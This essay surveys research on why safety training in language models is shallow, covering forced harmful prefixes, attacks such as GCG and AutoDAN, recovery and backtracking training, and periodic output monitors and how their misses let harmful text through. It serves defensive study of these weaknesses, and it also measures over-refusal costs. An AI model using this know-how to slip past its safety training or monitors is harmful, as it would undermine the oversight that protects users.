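Safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues showed this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They ran the same harmful answers through safety-trained models and their base models, which have had no safety training, and compared the next-token probabilities at each position.

Changing the first few tokens of its answers is enough to make a model look safe. When Qi and colleagues forced the base version of Llama 2 to begin its answers with "I cannot fulfill", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 5.4%, because text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one.

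Safety training gives weak protection when the model does not write the opening of its answer. The safety-trained Llama 2 gave no harmful answers to 330 harmful requests when it wrote its own opening. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were forced, it went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. Forcing 40 tokens raised that rate only to 57.0%.

Qi and colleagues argue that models often fail to return to refusal after a harmful opening because their training data contains few examples of doing so. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it samples itself, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely samples a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

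### Young's gradient theorem

Young offers a mathematical explanation. Training uses the gradient of expected harm to find the parameter change that lowers it fastest. Young uses the martingale property of expected harm to split this gradient into one contribution from each token position. Each contribution is the covariance between the expected harm after the next token and how strongly that token's log-probability responds to a change in the parameters.

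Take the earlier prefix from which "However" has a 10% chance of coming next. It would raise the recovery probability to 65%, and any other token would lower it to 15%. If a completed answer has a harm score of 1 and a recovered one has a score of 0, the expected harm is 0.35 after "However" and 0.85 after anything else. Making "However" one percentage point more likely lowers expected harm by

0.01 × (0.85 − 0.35) = 0.005

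Training therefore makes the model more likely to write "However". If the expected harm were the same after every possible next token, changing the tokens' probabilities would not change the expected harm, and this position would contribute nothing to the gradient.

Young defines the harm horizon as the shortest opening of a response that settles its harm score. Later tokens can't change the score, so the gradient is zero at their positions. Young concludes that standard training can't teach a model to recover past that point, however much data or computing power the developer uses.

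### How far the theorem reaches

The gradient is exactly zero only if the opening determines the harm score whatever the model writes next, which is a very strict condition. Under plain sampling, a refusal is always possible, so the condition fails if an answer that returns to refusal halfway gets a lower harm score than one that doesn't. In the two-ending chain, for example, the expected harm stays at 0.80 until the answer ends, so the harm horizon is the end of the answer. The condition would hold only for a harm score that ignores later text, such as one from a judge that reads just the first sentence.

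Young also proves a result for cases where later tokens matter a little, which is more useful for real models. The less a position's token changes the expected harm on average, the smaller the limit on that position's contribution. A model that seldom recovers therefore gets little training signal to recover more often. If the chance of "However" is 10%, a small increase in its log-odds lowers expected harm 90,000 times as much as the same increase would if the chance were one in a million. The average is also over text that the model writes itself, so harmful prefixes that it rarely produces have little effect on the average, which fits the explanation from Qi and colleagues.

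A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so training it to refuse at the start also changes its later tokens. Young accounts for this in an appendix, arguing that the later changes are irrelevant to safety because they are uncorrelated with expected harm. This doesn't show that the recovery hazard stays the same. Expected harm is constant past the harm horizon, so it is uncorrelated with any change there, even a large rise in refusals.

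Young predicts that a safety-trained model deep in a harmful answer is about as likely to begin a recovery as its base model. Young's paper has no experiments, but in *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) forced harmful prefixes on four sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3. The base models continued unsafely 82% to 92% of the time, and the instruction-tuned versions 61% to 77%. Ordinary training therefore seems to have some effect beyond the opening of an answer. This isn't a clean test of Young's prediction, because some of the prefixes may have ended before the harm was settled, and a safe continuation need not be a refusal.

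### A signal that fades instead of vanishing

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue instead that the training signal is stronger for early tokens, because they influence everything after them, and fades with position. On this view, training starts to change the later tokens but doesn't finish.

They looked for the unfinished parts by counting base-favored tokens, to which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. They found about 45 at the start of harmful answers and 35 after the fifteenth token, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless answers. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words.

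These counts are weak evidence of unfinished training. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so whenever two models differ, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability than the other model does. The counts were also highest at the start, where safety training had changed the model most. The comparison used a Llama 3.1 base model and a Llama 3 instruction-tuned model, so some of the differences may come from the change of version.

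The remedy based on this idea works well anyway. Bach and colleagues trained models to give lower scores in harmful contexts to tokens that the base model favors, and then made the models begin their answers with harmful text.

| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

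In the reduced chain, this makes a complying answer less likely to keep complying. We can't tell from the results which explanation is right, because both predict that an extra training signal at later positions would help.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) counts somewhat against Young's broader conclusion. It compared ordinary training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with a version that presents the pairs in stages. The staged version suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100, even though the training included no examples of refusing midway. It can do this because such training lowers the probability of every token in a rejected answer, even if the model would never have written that answer. However, the model could still switch to a different unsafe wording, so the suppression doesn't show that it would return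 to refusal.

### Training on refusals in the middle of an answer

The most direct remedy is to train the model on examples of recovery. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests with harmful answers, cut each answer off and attached a refusal. Half the time they kept none of the harmful answer, and otherwise they kept between 1 and 100 tokens. One example gives the first step of a bomb recipe and then switches to "I cannot fulfill your request". They fine-tuned Llama 2 on a mix of these examples and ordinary instructions.

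| Forced tokens | Harmful before training | Harmful after training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

This training raises the chance of moving directly from a complying state to refusal, and the two-ending chain gives a rough estimate of how much. At 40 tokens, the ratio of safe to harmful answers rose 28-fold, from 43:57 to 95.5:4.5. If every safe answer is a recovery and the completion hazard hasn't changed, the recovery hazard must also have risen 28-fold.

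The gain was smaller when the model wrote the harmful opening itself. Against GCG, an attack that adds a string of optimized gibberish to the prompt, the share of harmful answers to AdvBench requests fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness dropped from 51.8% to 49.5%.

These forced prefixes were short. Measurements on Gemma after 500 forced tokens suggest that the benefit shrinks as the prefix gets longer and can disappear after brief fine-tuning on harmless data.

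### A penalty for failing to recover

Young proposes adding a recovery penalty to the training objective. The penalty applies at every position in a set of harmful texts and grows as the probability of a recovery token falls. Recovery tokens are tokens that often begin a refusal, such as "I" or "Sorry".

Past the harm horizon, the best response to this penalty has a simple form. The log-odds of a recovery token (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of all other tokens) go up by a fixed amount β:

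new log-odds = old log-odds + β

Adding 5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^5, or about 148, and adding 10 multiplies them by about 22,000. As an example, we assume that the base chance is one in a million at every token, and we ignore completion.

| Added to the log-odds | Chance of a recovery token at each step | Chance of at least one in 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.05% |
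| 5 | 0.015% | 7% |
| 10 | 2.2% | over 99.99% |

Young's formula can also discount the shift at later positions. If β starts at 10 and falls by 1% per token, the chance of a recovery token within 500 tokens is only 23%, and nearly all of that chance comes early in the text.

The shift isn't quite constant either, because the penalty is averaged over the chosen harmful texts, while the measure of how much the model has changed is averaged over the model's own output. In an appendix, Young corrects for this by multiplying β by the ratio between a prefix's probability in the harmful texts and its probability in the model's output. If a prefix is 100 times as common in the harmful texts, a β of 0.1 has the effect of a β of 10. The result also assumes that training can adjust every prefix separately, which a real network can't do.

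A recovery token such as "I" can begin a refusal ("I cannot help with that") or continue the harmful answer ("I recommend using a larger container"), and the penalty does not distinguish between the two. If only one recovery token in five led to a real refusal, the chance of refusal within 500 tokens would be 1.5% with a shift of 5 and 88% with a shift of 10. A developer who uses this penalty should measure completed refusals, because the model could satisfy the objective by writing "I" more often without refusing more often.

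### Starting again after a harmful opening

Backtracking adds a transition from a harmful answer to a fresh one. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned models on unsafe openings followed by the reset token and a safe answer. They then used pairs of better and worse responses to train the models to reset rather than continue an unsafe answer, and not to reset from a safe answer to an unsafe one.

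The second stage made a large difference. The table shows how often the models reset and how often their final answers were unsafe after a forced compliant opening.

| | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Resets without forced text, after stage one | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Resets without forced text, after stage two | 60.6% | 49.9% |
| Resets with forced text, after stage one | 56.7% | 66.7% |
| Resets with forced text, after stage two | 92.7% | 98.9% |
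| Unsafe with forced text, no backtracking | 50.4% | 85.0% |
| Unsafe with forced text, after stage two | 11.6% | 2.6% |

These figures show that a reset doesn't always lead to a safe answer. Llama failed to reset in 1.1% of answers, but 2.6% were unsafe, so at least 1.5% were unsafe despite a reset. For Gemma, it was at least 4.3%. The problem is worse with AutoDAN, an attack that rewrites prompts to make them more persuasive. Under this attack, Llama reset in 84.5% of answers, but 37.0% of all answers were unsafe, so at least a quarter of the answers with a reset were unsafe. The attacker's prompt and the discarded text both stay in the model's context, and they can make the new answer unsafe too.

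Many resets were unnecessary. Without backtracking, only about 5% of Llama's answers to the same harmful prompts were unsafe, but the trained model reset half the time. This may be because the training pairs didn't discourage moving from one safe answer to another. On those prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first useful word, and the system produced 12% less useful text per second. On ordinary prompts, the models almost never reset.

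Zhang and colleagues also tried making resets less likely by subtracting a constant from the reset token's score, the reverse of Young's shift. Subtracting 5 removed most of the delay with little loss of safety. This is consistent with the chain if the model was nearly certain to reset when text became harmful. A reset probability of 99.9% would still be 87% after the subtraction, and the model could still reset at later tokens. Subtracting 20 only doubled the unsafe rate, to about 3%, compared with 5% without backtracking, so some of the benefit probably comes from safer openings.

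### Erasing only part of an answer

Restarting is wasteful if a long and useful answer contains one offensive sentence. With *BSAFE*, the model marks the harmful passage, repeats it and writes a replacement. In the forced-prefix test with Gemma 2 and Llama 3, this method reduced unsafe continuations to between 5.0% and 6.3%. But repeating the passage takes time, and the harmful text appears twice in the model's context.

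Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, replaced this with a command to go back a given number of tokens. The program removes those tokens from what the user sees but keeps them in the model's context. The exact chain therefore never returns to an earlier state, because the prefix now contains the harmful passage and the command to erase it. A tester who restarts the model from the visible text alone would be measuring a different process.

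The model learns when to use the command from a judge's rewards:

- A safe answer, or a successful correction, earns 1.
- A failed correction earns −0.2.
- An unnecessary correction earns −0.5.
- A violation that the model doesn't correct earns −1.

If corrections always succeed, backtracking is the better choice whenever the chance of a violation is above 43%. A developer who wanted fewer unnecessary corrections could raise that threshold by increasing the penalty for them.

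On harmful requests from real conversations, the method reduced unsafe answers from 24–28% to 1–2%. When harmful text appeared partway through an answer that began harmlessly, unsafe continuations fell from at least 68% to at most 7%. Scores on general knowledge and math tests barely changed.

Sel and colleagues then blocked the erase command in a trained model, and its unsafe rate rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for the ordinary model. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting harmful text rather than avoiding it. If the program shows text immediately, the user may see much of what the model later erases.

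### Training reasoning models on flawed reasoning

For a reasoning model, the relevant transition is from unsafe hidden reasoning to a safe answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave four models the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning. The four models' average share of safe answers fell from 58% to 37%.

The training method RECAP starts some training answers with flawed reasoning from another model and rewards a good final answer. The flawed reasoning favors compliance when the request is harmful and refusal when it is harmless, so the model learns to turn back from unnecessary refusals as well as from harmful answers.

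The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| | Original | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| Safe answers after forced unsafe reasoning | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Helpfulness score on harmless requests (XSTest) | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model safer but less helpful on harmless requests, whereas RECAP improved both safety and helpfulness. RECAP worked best when about half of the training prompts included flawed reasoning. When every harmful prompt included it, the model didn't learn to start safely by itself.

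In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang and colleagues use a guard model to find where a model's reasoning first becomes unsafe, store the text up to that point and later train the model to continue safely from it. They report that recovery stayed fairly stable as the unsafe prefixes grew longer. For Qwen3-8B, prefixes from the model's own unsafe reasoning worked better than the outside prefixes supplied by the RECAP method.

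Recovery was much less common when the harm was hard to recognize. In one test, the forced reasoning gradually made a harmful request seem less serious. *Self-ReSET* raised the share of safe answers from 0% to 23.5% for one model and 37% for another, while RECAP reached only 2.0% and 10.5%. The model apparently needs to detect the harm before it can return to refusal, so a single average hazard for all unsafe reasoning would be misleading.

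A run-time monitor can also help a model recover without further training. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) describes one that inserts "Wait, think safely" when a safety score falls too low. On one benchmark, it reduced the success rate of attacks on a model from 63.3% to 5.7%, and intervening in the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough. In the reduced chain, the inserted words move the answer to a different state, and the model's chance of recovery has to be measured again from there.

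### Checking the answer at regular intervals

An outside program can also check the answer every so often and stop it. Suppose that it checks every 100 tokens and catches harmful text 90% of the time. If the harmful text begins just after a check and continues until a check catches it, the average number of harmful tokens is

100 / 0.90 = 111

This assumes that misses are independent, so a harmful answer missed at one check still has a 90% chance of being caught at the next. If 10% of harmful answers always escape, the program still catches 90% at the first check, but the rest run to the end, and the average then depends on how long those answers are.

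| Length of the harmful answer | Average shown, independent misses | Average shown, 10% always escape |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 111 | 140 |
| 1,000 tokens | 111 | 190 |
| 3,000 tokens | 111 | 390 |

Checking twice as often would halve the average for independent misses, but it would do nothing about answers that always escape.

There seems to be no published test of whether misses are independent. The closest evidence is mixed. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues found that harm became easier to detect at an inserted assistant header as the answer grew longer, so later checks may catch what earlier ones missed. But the disguised reasoning in the *Self-ReSET* test suggests that some harmful text is consistently hard to recognize, and an attacker can search for such text.

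A tester could find out whether the checks' misses are independent by running every check on 1,000 harmful answers without stopping any of them. If each check misses 10% and the misses are independent, about 10 answers should get past both of the first two checks. If 60 do, the second check misses 60% of the answers that the first one missed. The tester should also try answers designed to evade the checks, because ordinary answers may give too low a miss rate.

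### Comparing recovery, harmful text and false refusals

The five-state chain can put different kinds of safeguard on the same scale. The next table starts from the early state and counts tokens written in the deep state as harmful detail. The sizes of the changes are illustrative:

- **Early training** raises the chance of refusing from early from 10% to 30% per block.
- **Deep training** adds a 10% chance per block of refusing from deep.
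- **Deep training with erasure** does the same, but the program shows nothing until the answer ends and deletes the harmful text if the model refuses.
- **Outside checks** stop 90% of unfinished answers every 100 tokens, with independent misses.

| Safeguard | Model recovers | Answer runs to completion | Average harmful detail shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 62% | 130 tokens |
| Early training | 56% | 44% | 93 tokens |
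| Deep training | 64% | 36% | 74 tokens |
| Deep training with erasure | 64% | 36% | 38 tokens |
| Outside checks | 29% | 17% | 35 tokens |

Outside checks give the lowest recovery probability in the table because they stop some answers that would have recovered later. Ranking the safeguards by recovery alone would put outside checks last, even though they let through the fewest completed answers and the least harmful detail. Erasure doesn't change the recovery probability, but it halves the harmful detail that users see and makes them wait for the whole answer.

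False refusals can change the ranking again. In the *Self-ReSET* experiments, STAR-1, which trains a model on examples of safe reasoning, raised a Qwen model's safety score on direct harmful requests from 40.1 to 98.1 but lowered its compliance with the harmless requests in XSTest from 91.2% to 73.6%. With *Self-ReSET*, the model scored 97.5 on the same harmful requests and complied with 96.4% of the harmless ones.

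The rarer harmful answers are, the more harmless answers outside checks stop for each harmful one they catch. Suppose 10 answers in 10,000 are harmful, every answer is 1,000 tokens long, and each of ten checks wrongly flags harmless text 0.5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the program stops about 490 harmless answers to catch at most 10 harmful ones. Requiring two flags in a row reduces the harmless answers stopped to about two, but it raises the average amount of harmful text shown from 111 tokens to 235, even if misses are independent.
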